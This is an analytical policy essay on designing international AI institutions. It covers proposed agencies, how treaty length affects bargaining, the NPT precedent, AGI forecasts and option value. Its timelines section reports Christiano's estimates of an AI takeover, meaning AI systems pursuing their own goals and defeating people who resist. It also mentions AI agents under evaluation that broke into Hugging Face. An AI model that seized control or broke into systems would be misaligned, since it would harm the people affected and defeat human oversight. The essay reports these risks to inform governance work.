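The Security Council's meeting on AI in the autumn of 2026 had a similar problem. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, written by a former chief of staff at the OECD, reports that Yoshua Bengio was the only invited speaker from outside the industry. Apart from the representatives of member countries, the speakers included no women and nobody from the Global South or civil society.

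Drafting before a crisis gives founders a chance to include people whom a rushed process would leave out, although they would still be excluded if the same small group wrote the draft. Haste also causes technical mistakes. Officials may write rules for the incident they have just seen and miss the next kind, and such rules can be hard to change. Wilkinson and colleagues rightly call their approach "second-best", and it also assumes that the crisis leaves governments able to respond.

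### The call for an international AI agency

*We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026), published on the day the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva, calls for a blueprint for an international AI agency. Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall both took part in the work of the UN advisory body, which had declined to recommend such an agency less than two years earlier.

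They name three changes since 2023. AI has developed faster, relations between states have hardened, and the effects on society have become easier to see. They no longer regard the risks as speculative, citing AI agents, new cyber capabilities and growing evidence of disruption to jobs. They also give four reasons why present arrangements fall short:

- AI advances faster than governments can legislate or hire regulators.
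- National rules differ, although companies, models and harms cross borders.
- Companies ask for trust while resisting outside scrutiny and liability.
- A few countries and firms may capture the benefits while everyone shares the risks.

The proposed agency is more modest than its name suggests. It would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build regulatory capacity, and give them a place to share information about the most advanced systems. It would not license every model or have the inspection and enforcement powers that the advisory body had considered. A coalition of willing states, scientists and companies could start the work without a universal treaty, building on the existing network of national AI institutes.

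Faster AI development and clearer harm increase the need for an agency, but greater geopolitical tension makes a powerful one less likely. The coalition is a sensible answer to part of this problem. States such as Britain, Singapore and India could collect evidence and agree on tests without permission from the United States or China, but they could not verify what companies in those two countries were doing. Chesterman and Hall accept that both countries will be indispensable in the long run, but don't want either to delay the start.

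Chesterman and Hall disagree with Wilkinson and colleagues about whether a coalition should start building an agency before a crisis. For the limited tasks that Chesterman and Hall propose, starting early seems right, because a body that is already working saves time when the crisis comes. The disagreement has little effect on what an advisory body should do in 2027, since both groups want institutional designs prepared now.

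### Two designs with a long horizon

Haydn Belfield of Cambridge describes a much larger system of four institutions in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which he wrote in 2024 and posted in 2025. He thinks they may take "years or decades" to build, and divides each into phases.

| Institution | Early steps | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| National regulation | Companies notify governments before the largest training runs | Regulators approve runs in advance, audit data centres and decide on releases |
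| International AI Agency | National institutes test advanced models and work together | The agency monitors safeguards and tries out inspections |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Each advanced chip gets an identity and an entry in a registry | Inspectors audit chips at random, and manufacturers add security features |
| US-led partnership with allies | Governments and companies run a pilot project | The project absorbs other frontier efforts, then seeks agreements with adversaries |

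The system relies on controlling access to chips, so states without regulation certified by the agency could not import the most advanced ones. Belfield thinks this could work because many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each controlled nuclear good. He acknowledges that the plan assumes the most capable AI will continue to need ever more computing power, and that better algorithms or training spread across many sites could undermine the plan.

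*A Narrow Path* works backward from the goal of solving the problem of human extinction risk for at least twenty years, and proposes a plan in three phases. In the first, countries immediately introduce laws and institutions that stop anyone from developing superintelligence for twenty years. In the second, international institutions keep those controls from collapsing under rivalry between states or secret development. In the third, researchers use the time to build a science of intelligence and ways to keep powerful AI under human control.

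The twenty years is a target for how long the bar on superintelligence should last, not a forecast of how long the work will take. The phases depend on "correct execution", which would be difficult for rival governments. Belfield's plan would still be useful if only partly implemented, because it would let companies and states continue to train frontier models under supervision, whereas a single country could cause the bar to fail.

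Other proposals have a different end point. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people have developed and put in place proper safeguards. Under a plan reported in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), the United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown that spreads development over perhaps ten years instead of one. An agreement that ends on a condition doesn't require states to guess a date, but it leaves them to argue over whether they have met the condition.

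### Objections to twenty-year plans

Long-range designs can depend on arrangements that don't last. Belfield's plan built on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked about four months after the paper's date. The international network of safety institutes still exists, but its new name refers to measurement and evaluation. Losing one foundation so soon is a bad sign for a plan that may take decades. Founders can limit this risk by choosing early steps they would want even if the later ones never came, as a chip registry could be useful without an international agency.

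Another objection concerns consent. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) warns of "governance dependency", in which rules made elsewhere shape African AI systems without reflecting African priorities. According to Berliner Zeitung, Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at the November summit that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the July Dialogue had never before taken part in an AI debate.

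An institution designed now will also govern people who had no say in its design. A child born in 2027 will turn 18 in 2045 under rules written before she could object to them. Wider membership would give more countries a say in those rules, but it wouldn't help her generation. The only remedy for that is to let later governments change the rules or leave.

Long delays also harm people alive now. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. In his models, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, but this result depends on counting only the interests of existing people and leaving out everyone who might be born later. The result is not an argument against an agency that collects incident reports. But it is a serious objection to a fixed twenty-year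 ban on development, whose supporters need to explain why people who are old or ill today should bear the harm of waiting.

Finally, AI may transform society before any of these institutions is ready. Reed reports on the Effective Altruism Forum that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years. If he is right, an inspectorate that takes five years to build will open too late. Irving concludes that governments should slow the race now. Short timelines weaken the case for building institutions slowly, but they make a finished draft more valuable, because nobody would have time to write one from scratch.

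*A Narrow Path*, the plan with the most explicit twenty-year horizon, answers this objection with a first phase meant to create the time that the later phases need. If its bar on developing superintelligence held, international institutions would have twenty years to develop, but if it failed, the later phases would probably be irrelevant. The plan therefore depends most heavily on what a few governments do in its first year or two.

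## How an agreement's length changes what states will accept

*A Narrow Path* proposes that governments bar superintelligence for twenty years. Governments would bargain over the length of such a commitment as well as its content. A cap on training runs that does a country little harm over five years could determine whose companies dominate an industry over twenty. A government might therefore accept a rule for five years but refuse the same rule for twenty. Theorists disagree about whether a long term makes agreement harder or easier.

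### Easier to enforce, harder to agree

Analysis usually starts with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two states both gain if they keep an agreement, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. Both cheat if they play only once, but when they play every year with no known end, each can threaten to stop cooperating for good if it catches the other cheating.

Let R be what a state gets each year when both comply, T what it gets when it alone cheats, and P what it gets when both cheat, with T greater than R and R greater than P. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of benefit next year. Complying for ever is worth R / (1 − δ). Cheating brings T once and P in every later year, which is worth T + δP / (1 − δ). Compliance is at least as good when

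δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

Suppose a state gets 5 from breaking an agreement while the other keeps it (T), 3 if both keep it (R) and 1 if both break it (P). If one breach ends cooperation for good, the states will keep cooperating only if each values the next period's payoff at least half as much as the current one (δ ≥ 0.5). States meet this condition more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time and care about those later years. In the 1980s many scholars concluded that a long "shadow of the future" makes cooperation more likely.

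Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepts this as an account of enforcement. But states have to choose an agreement before they can enforce it, and there are nearly always several versions that both would prefer to no agreement. In his model, two states hold out for their preferred versions, though the delay harms both, until one gives way. They then play the repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen version.

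For the enforcement stage, Fearon adds the time it takes to notice cheating. An agreement that gives one state z units a year and the other 1 − z will hold if both of these are true:

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c₁) / (a − z)]

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c₂) / (a − (1 − z))]

Here r is the yearly rate at which states discount the future, so patient states have a low r. Δ is the delay in years before a state detects cheating and responds, a is the yearly gain from cheating during that delay, c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without cooperation, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose cheating brings 10 units a year, each state loses 1 unit a year without cooperation, and they split the benefit equally. At a discount rate of 5%, the agreement holds if states detect cheating and respond within 2.9 years. At 20%, they would have to do so within about nine months.

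Patience has the opposite effect on bargaining. Suppose one version of a treaty gives a state an advantage worth 1 unit a year, starting immediately, and δ is 0.95. Over five years the advantage is worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴, or about 4.5 units. Over twenty years it is worth about 12.8 units, while the loss from each year without a treaty stays the same.

Suppose a state gets 3 units a year from the worse version of an agreement, 4 from the better version and nothing without an agreement, and expects 3 a year after the term ends. If it were certain that its rival would eventually give way, it would gain by holding out for one year, but not two, to get the better version of a five-year agreement. For a twenty-year agreement, it would gain by holding out for three years, but not four.

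Neither side can be certain of this, so Fearon works out how long the standoff lasts on average. If the two versions give the first state x and y units a year, with x the larger, and the states don't settle at once, the expected wait in years is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

In his example, x is 1, y is 0, each state loses 5 a year without a deal and r is 10%. The expected wait is one year, with a 63% chance of agreement within that time. Halving r to 5% doubles the expected wait to two years. A shorter agreement also reduces the average wait, because the gains from cooperating run out sooner.

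The result depends on negotiators having only two versions to choose from. In standard models where they can compromise between them and know each other's priorities, they usually agree immediately, however patient they are. Standoffs can return when neither side knows how badly the other needs a deal, because each may hold out to show that it can manage without one.

Some direct evidence supports this effect. In *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) compared a random sample of agreements on different subjects. Agreements without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as those with a fixed term or a short expected life. But negotiators choose the term, and the issues they try to settle permanently may be harder to negotiate for other reasons. The finding is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect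 Fearon predicted than for any forecast that shortening a particular treaty's term would halve its negotiating time.

### What this implies for an AI treaty

Suppose the United States and China were negotiating a limit on the largest training runs. They would have to decide where to set the limit, how to count computing power spread over several sites, and whether to exempt existing models. On the figures above, an exemption that favoured the current leader would be worth nearly three times as much over twenty years as over five, so both governments would have more reason to fight over it in a longer agreement.

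The state that loses less while there is no agreement can wait longer, so it tends to get the terms it prefers. John Foster Dulles, then US secretary of state, reasoned this way about nuclear arms in June 1955. He wrote that the Soviet economy couldn't match American military output indefinitely, and that the bargaining power this gave the United States should not be "cheaply relinquished". Fearon treats the arms race of those years as a costly standoff over the terms on which it would end. But the political scientist Matthew Evangelista thinks most American officials preferred the race to any agreement they could have reached. If so, a shorter treaty would not have helped. A government that expects to win an AI race outright may likewise not want any treaty.

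In talks among many states, a government that holds out also risks the others signing without it, which gives it more reason not to wait. This threat would have little effect on the United States, because it has most of the world's leading computing power, and an agreement to limit training would limit very little without it.

A short term would make an AI treaty easier to negotiate, but if inspections took as long to start as the IAEA's did, a five-year treaty would expire just as its inspectors began work. States could avoid this by setting up a permanent inspectorate and giving a short term only to the limits they disagree about. They would then have to renegotiate those limits every few years, but with the inspectors already in place.

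### The veil of uncertainty

In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan gave a reason to expect long agreements to be easier to reach than short ones. People choosing a general rule that will last a long time can't tell how it will affect them. Behind this "veil of uncertainty" they tend to accept fair rules, because any of them may end up in the weaker position. This uncertainty is real, whereas people behind John Rawls's better-known veil of ignorance only imagine not knowing who they are. Brennan and Buchanan expected the uncertainty to grow the longer a rule was meant to last. The political scientist Oran Young applied their idea to international agreements, arguing that negotiators who can't foresee how an arrangement will affect their own countries have more reason to look for one that suits everybody.

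MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that rivals might share power over AI only while neither knows who will win. At present, there seems to be little such uncertainty. The United Nations panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Companies in these two countries also develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Every government can therefore already tell which side of a rule on large training runs it would be on in 2027.

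The 2040s are harder to predict, so a long agreement does add some uncertainty. The table applies this to the advantage of 1 unit a year, again with a discount factor of 0.95. In the second column, the state is sure to keep its lead. In the third, its expected advantage halves every five years because rivals may catch up.

| Length of agreement | Value if the lead is certain to last | Value if the expected lead halves every five years |
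|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 years | 8.0 | 4.9 |
| 20 years | 12.8 | 5.7 |
| No end date | 20.0 | 5.8 |

Uncertainty about the future removes most of the extra value of a longer agreement, but the state leading in AI would still prefer favourable rules that last twenty years to ones that last five. It would prefer the shorter agreement only if it thought it could well fall behind and feared that more than it valued staying ahead. Neither Washington nor Beijing has shown much sign of planning for falling behind.

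Governments can predict how some rules will affect them more easily than others. Any country with large data centres might one day have to report a dangerous accident, and any country might need the warning, so governments have reason to want a fair rule on emergency notification. They have similar reason to want fair voting rules if the subjects of future votes are unknown. A cap on computing power, by contrast, has obvious winners and losers from the first day. Negotiators could therefore expect less resistance to a long-lasting agreement on notification than to a long-lasting cap.

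### Short terms as insurance

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, starts from the same uncertainty and expects states to respond with shorter agreements. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) models two cautious states that don't know how an agreement will divide the gains between them. They can sign one long agreement, or a shorter one that they renegotiate using what they have learned. The more uncertain the division of gains, the more a second negotiation is worth the effort. But outcomes also change for reasons unrelated to the agreement, which she calls noise. A lot of noise means that states learn less from experience and have less reason to renegotiate.

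In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) tested the idea on a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. The results strongly supported her predictions that states use finite terms more often when uncertainty is high and when they are more averse to risk, and less often when such terms are burdensome.

The measure of uncertainty relies on judgement. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) explains that coders rated uncertainty as high if shocks could substantially change who gained, or if there was great doubt about how the agreement would work in practice. Separate teams coded the problem and the treaty's provisions so that knowing a treaty's length would not influence the rating. By then the sample had grown to 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004, and 60% of them involved high uncertainty. One example,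 from Koremenos's 2009 working paper, is a 1974 agreement between Denmark and Sweden on pollution in the strait between them. When they signed, nobody knew how much pollution the water could take before the damage became permanent.

Finite terms were more common than indefinite ones in this sample. Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law* (2016) puts the finite share at just over half for environmental agreements and more than 80% for economic ones. But Laurens, Hollway and Morin state in *Checking for Updates* that most international agreements are indefinite. The share may depend on which agreements one counts, so the link between uncertainty and length is more useful here than the overall share.

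That link also needs qualification. Copelovitch and Putnam (2014), in *Design in Context*, reanalysed the 2005 data and found that states with earlier agreements between them were more likely to set time limits, and that those agreements changed how much uncertainty mattered. The United States and China have little history of agreements on AI, so they may be less inclined towards a time limit than uncertainty alone would suggest. The sample also includes only completed treaties, so it can't show how many failed talks a shorter term would have saved.

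A limited term probably made agreement possible in the coffee trade. The 1962 International Coffee Agreement set export quotas to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers wanted room to grow, as they expected to. Koremenos argues that the dispute would have been intractable without a limited term. States changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in the first agreement to 30.8% in the last. Computing power is similarly divided between an established leader and countries that hope to catch up, but their gains could threaten the leader's security, whereas larger coffee harvests elsewhere never threatened Brazil's.

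In 2001, Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal proposed a broader set of conjectures. They distinguished between flexibility that lets one state depart from a rule in special circumstances and flexibility that lets all the parties change the deal. They expected agreements to be more flexible when the future is uncertain and when states disagree sharply over who should gain, and less flexible when many states take part, because renegotiation is then harder. According to Koremenos, the conjecture about uncertainty received the most support in the accompanying case studies. Uncertainty and disagreement over gains both favour a flexible AI treaty between the United States and China. A treaty among 193 states would be much harder to reopen, however uncertain its subject.

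### The non-proliferation treaty's twenty-five years

The best-known case is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Neither the American draft of 1965 nor the Soviet draft of 1967 had an end date. Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* describes how American allies in Europe objected. A German official feared that the treaty would stop his country's industry from keeping up with modern technology. Switzerland could hardly imagine a permanent commitment in a field as fast-moving and unpredictable as nuclear science. Italy's delegate warned against imprisoning future generations in "an iron corset", which might burst if it could not adjust to history.

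Italy proposed a renewable term, with a right to leave on six months' notice. The Soviet Union rejected such an easy exit, and the final draft set the term at twenty-five years, though Germany preferred five to ten. One historian of the negotiations suggests that the figure reflected the age of the nuclear era, then barely twenty-five years old. By that reasoning, a 2027 treaty on the kind of AI that reached the public with ChatGPT in late 2022 would last about five years.

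At the end of the term, the treaty required a conference at which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In 1995 they made it permanent. The European allies had dropped their objections, and the main resistance came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Critics complained that the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm, and some proposed rolling or conditional extensions to keep pressure on them.

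Koremenos uses the treaty as her main example of states learning how an agreement works before they commit to it. Learning fits the outcome but explains only part of it. Onderco points out that the United States also gave its allies conventional military assistance and credible promises of protection, and that attitudes to nuclear weapons changed in several European countries. The fixed term gave governments time to deal with their fears in other ways as well as to see how the treaty worked.

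States without nuclear weapons also lost a bargaining tool when the treaty became permanent, because they could no longer threaten to let it expire. The German research institute SWP (2026) reports that the review conference in spring 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The loss of that threat can't fully explain these failures, because the conferences of 2000 and 2010 reached agreement after the extension. Still, countries that accept limits on AI in return for promised benefits would have reason to insist on a deadline for the leading powers to deliver them.

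### Where the theory fits AI badly

All these models treat a state as a single actor that controls what it bargains over, but in AI, companies hold much of the capability. A government that signs a limit has to impose it on firms whose executives and investors may look only a few years ahead, and those firms can lobby against the treaty before and after it is signed. Fearon partly allows for this by noting that leaders often need to win over agencies and interest groups at home before they can make a new offer, which helps to explain why negotiators stick to a few fixed positions instead of splitting the difference. If AI companies made new offers harder in this way, his two-version model would fit the bargaining better, but it would still be little help in predicting whether the companies complied.

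Compliance may also be hard to observe, partly because of the weaknesses in testing that the United Nations panel describes. In Fearon's condition, this means a long detection delay Δ. If the delay is too long, no version of the treaty is enforceable and states have nothing serious to bargain over. In that case, Fearon expects them to discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign vague agreements, or not negotiate at all. Cold War arms control followed this pattern. Serious talks in the early 1960s produced a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each side could detect for itself. Limits on missiles had to wait for reconnaissance satellites.

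Until AI has some equivalent of those satellites, the length of a treaty on training may matter less than it seems. States can easily accept a permanent agreement that requires little of them. Koremenos makes this point about human rights treaties and argues that the short coffee agreements committed the United States more deeply than the indefinite treaty against racial discrimination did.

The threat of retaliation also deters cheating only if the victim would still be able to retaliate. Fearon notes that this condition can fail in civil wars, where a faction that breaks a settlement and seizes power may permanently weaken its opponents. If a year of secret training could give one country a similarly lasting lead in AI, the threat of later retaliation would not deter it from cheating, and a longer treaty would be no easier to enforce than a shorter one.

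Renegotiation may work less well for AI than it did for coffee. New algorithms and investment will keep changing AI capabilities whether or not a treaty is in force, so after five years governments may struggle to tell what the treaty achieved. In Koremenos's terms, AI's high uncertainty favours a short agreement, but its high noise counts against one. Her 2001 model also assumes that states renegotiate based on what they have learned, with their relative power unchanged. Brazil's share of the coffee quota took about two decades to fall by a fifth, whereas a country's position in AI could change much more within one five-year term.

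## How uncertainty about AI progress changes the choice

An institution that takes eight years to build could be ready for a harm ten years away, but not for one that arrives in three. Before proposing such an institution, an advisory body needs an *AI timeline*, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters disagree by decades, so it is safer to plan with a probability distribution, which spreads the chances over many years, than with a single date.

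### What forecasts show in late 2026

Forecasts now put the arrival of advanced AI much earlier than they did a few years ago. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by researchers at the American research organisation RAND, reviews the main forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The forecasts in the table use several other definitions, some stricter and some looser.

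| What the forecast covers | Earlier central estimate | Later central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task (surveys of AI researchers) | 2060, in 2022 | 2047, in 2023 |
| Full automation of labour (the same surveys) | 2164, in 2022 | 2116, in 2023 |
| AGI by a narrower test (Metaculus, a public forecasting site) | about 2070, in 2020 | about 2033, in early 2026 |
| AGI, projected from growth in computing power | about 2050, in 2020 | about 2030, in 2025 |

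An advisory body that relied on the Metaculus median would have thought in 2020 that it had fifty years to prepare, and by early 2026 that it had seven. The definition of the milestone matters as much as the trend in forecasts. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected the full automation of labour 69 years later than machines that outperform people at every task. Even for a single definition, changing the wording of the question could move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

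The RAND researchers find weaknesses in every method of forecasting AGI. Forecasters have tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were asked, though the data behind this finding are limited. Projections from computing power often rely on estimates of the brain's capacity that vary by orders of magnitude. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI itself.

Shorter-range forecasts are easier to check. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of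 hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Most forecasters had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none.

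Todd's own forecasts were among those he scored, and the 18 months covered a small number of questions. He attributes his errors to expecting a faster trend that began in 2024 to fall partway back to the old one, and to underestimating how quickly scores climb once they leave the bottom of a scale. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved. Forecasters who learn this way may not keep underestimating the pace of progress. But a body using 2023 or 2024 survey medians in 2027 should assume that the researchers would now give earlier dates.

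### Three years or several decades

In November 2026 Paul Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that people who tried to stop them would fail. Christiano helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots, later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

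He stressed that any number for this risk is a subjective opinion. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). If companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he thought the chance of a takeover would be roughly even. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, summarised another of his estimates as a one-in-three chance, without any slowdown, of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (quoted in Zvi, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026).

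Christiano's main reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, so that each advance speeds up the next. As evidence of the current pace, he cited a test of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. The share that AI systems completed acceptably rose from under 2% a year earlier to about 40% by November. In two months he had raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds, though he had little confidence in the data. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he also sees no evidence that progress will slow in the next four years.

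Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the effects of AI to unfold over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they accept that AI methods may improve quickly, but argue that companies then have to turn the methods into products, and organisations have to change how they work before the products make much difference. Electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners gained much from it only once they rebuilt their factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor describe slow change as their median expectation and put no probabilities on it.

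Narayanan stated the limits of this view more clearly in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote. He said that the framework holds unless a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He takes that possibility seriously but is "not particularly losing sleep over it". The two sides therefore disagree largely about whether AI can take over AI research and what would follow if it did. In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor published early evidence from two case studies that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research, according to the list of their essays in *At a glance*. At the pace Todd describes, that evidence could be out of date within months.

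They predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, and that prediction has already fared badly. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Their argument about slow adoption doesn't depend on that prediction and fits the economic record well so far.

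Christiano's warning is harder to assess from outside. He says three researchers from the evaluator METR spent weeks at Anthropic examining private data and reached a conclusion similar to his, but could not publish the results, so an advisory body can't check the evidence. His number is subjective, but that is not a reason to dismiss the warning, since Narayanan and Kapoor's median is also a judgement.

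### Capability, diffusion and what would help

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different events. RAND distinguishes the point when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that developed it, from the points when it is widely used and when it measurably affects society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Todd's results show that capabilities and economic effects are already advancing at different speeds, with capabilities well ahead of forecasts and the economy roughly where forecasters expected.

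When an institution needs to be ready depends on the harm it is meant to deal with. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were under evaluation, so that harm didn't depend on businesses adopting them. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about deliberate misuse in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). A company may need years to reorganise its work around AI, but an attacker can use a new capability straight away. Slow adoption therefore gives governments more time to prepare for job losses than for cyberattacks or a loss of control. RAND recommends linking safety measures to what AI can do, and workforce policies to what happens in the labour market.

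Even an accurate forecast of when AI will advance wouldn't show which institution would help. As RAND points out, a government that knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would make it less likely. To judge that, it needs conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a serious incident if states create an inspectorate and the chance if they don't. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. These are hard to score because only one of the conditions occurs. If states never create the inspectorate, nobody finds out whether the forecast of its effects was right.

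People's beliefs about timing affect what they recommend. In RAND's 2024 exercises, participants gave very different policy advice depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. An advisory body could reduce this effect by asking its members to choose an institution for each of several possible AGI arrival dates before discussing which date is most likely.

### When waiting pays

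Economists have a precise account of when it is worth waiting to learn more. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will later value it in its natural state. Development is permanent, but owners who preserve the area can still develop it later. Arrow and Fisher showed that even a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk should reduce the expected benefits of developing now to account for losing the choice to preserve the area. This reduction reflects *option value*, what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more.

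A simplified version shows what the value of waiting depends on. Suppose a government is considering a permanent measure. With probability p the measure will turn out well and bring a benefit of G, and otherwise it will do harm of L. If the government waits, it will learn which case is true and can then act only in the good one, but the delay will cost it a fraction d of the benefit. Waiting is better when

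(1 − p)L > pdG

The left side is the harm the government can expect to avoid by learning first, and the right side is the benefit it can expect to lose through delay. If p is 0.7, L is 50 and G is 100, waiting is better as long as delay loses less than about 21% of the benefit. The government would gain little by waiting if it could easily undo a mistake, since L would be small, and it would gain nothing if it learned nothing in the meantime.

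Delay can also eliminate the whole benefit, because the harm may occur before the measure takes effect. In that case d is 1, and waiting is better only if adopting the measure now would be expected to do more harm than good. This is why the possibility of irreversible harm favours acting sooner.

Each camp in the AI debate can claim that the other's choice is the irreversible one. Christiano describes a takeover as the end of human self-determination. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that controls on who may build powerful AI would permanently expand government power over research and publication. Option value doesn't settle this dispute, but it is a reason to prefer measures that a later government could withdraw.

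Uncertainty about AI progress also gives governments a reason to build some capacity early. *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, argues for keeping governments' choices open. It assumes that transformative AI may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, and that the capacity to govern it will take years to build. So a government that trains inspectors and evaluators now keeps the option of inspections, even if it never signs a treaty that requires them.

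Waiting is also useful only if someone collects new evidence in the meantime. Christiano complains that companies hold the key information. Narayanan and Kapoor treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right, which governments can pursue by monitoring how people use AI, requiring reports of harmful incidents and protecting whistleblowers. If an advisory body recommends waiting without any of these measures, the delay is unlikely to teach anyone much.

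### A worked example

An invented example shows how timelines, lead times and design quality interact. Suppose a severe harm of size 100 will arrive in year 3, year 10 or year 25. An advisory body has three basic options:

- a light measure, such as shared incident reporting, which is ready in year 1 and averts 20 of the harm;
- a full institution that governments start now, which is ready in year 8 and averts 60;
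- a full institution that governments start in year 5, which is ready in year 13 and averts 70, because its founders have learned more.

An institution that isn't ready when the harm arrives averts none of it.

A full institution started now will be ready for the second and third dates. If the probabilities of the three dates are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, it averts 0.7 × 60, or 42, on average. If governments wait until year 5, the institution will be ready only for the last date, so it averts 0.3 × 70, or 21. Governments could also introduce the light measure first and let the full institution take over in year 8. This averts (0.3 × 20) + (0.7 × 60), or 48.

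The table repeats the calculation for shorter and longer timelines, with the probabilities of the three dates in brackets.

| Option | Middling timelines (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | Short timelines (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | Long timelines (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light measure only | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Full institution started now | 42 | 18 | 54 |
| Full institution started in year 5 | 21 | 7 | 49 |
| Light measure, then full institution started now | 48 | 32 | 56 |
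| Light measure, then full institution started in year 5 | 35 | 25 | 55 |

On short timelines, the light measure alone does better than the full institution alone. The full institution does better when the chance of harm in year 3 is below two-thirds, so an advisory body choosing between these two options only has to judge whether the chance is above or below that level, and doesn't need to know the exact timeline. The light measure followed by a full institution started now does best in all three columns, although on long timelines it is barely ahead of the version that starts the institution in year 5.

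The case for waiting is that an early design may turn out to be useless. If the chance of that is q, starting the full institution now averts 42 × (1 − q) on middling timelines, which is less than the 21 from waiting only if q exceeds 50%. That threshold is 61% on short timelines and 9% on long ones. A better late design can't always make up for the delay. On middling timelines, even a perfect institution that averted all the harm from year 13 onward would average 30, compared with 42 for an early design that works.

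These thresholds also assume that the founders are stuck with a bad design. If they could tell by year 5 that it wouldn't work and start again, they would finish in year 13, at the same time as a government that had waited. An early start would then avert at least as much harm on average as waiting in all three columns, though it would cost more. Much of the value of waiting therefore comes from the assumption that founders can't correct their mistakes, which was also Collingridge's concern.

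The model leaves out many things, including cost, and it assumes the harm is certain to arrive. If the harm had only a 10% chance of arriving, an institution started now would avert 4.2 on average rather than 42, but its staff and inspections would cost just as much. The model also assumes that governments complete what they start. If they had only a 40% chance of completing the full institution, the average harm it averts on middling timelines would fall from 42 to about 17, below the 20 averted by the light measure.

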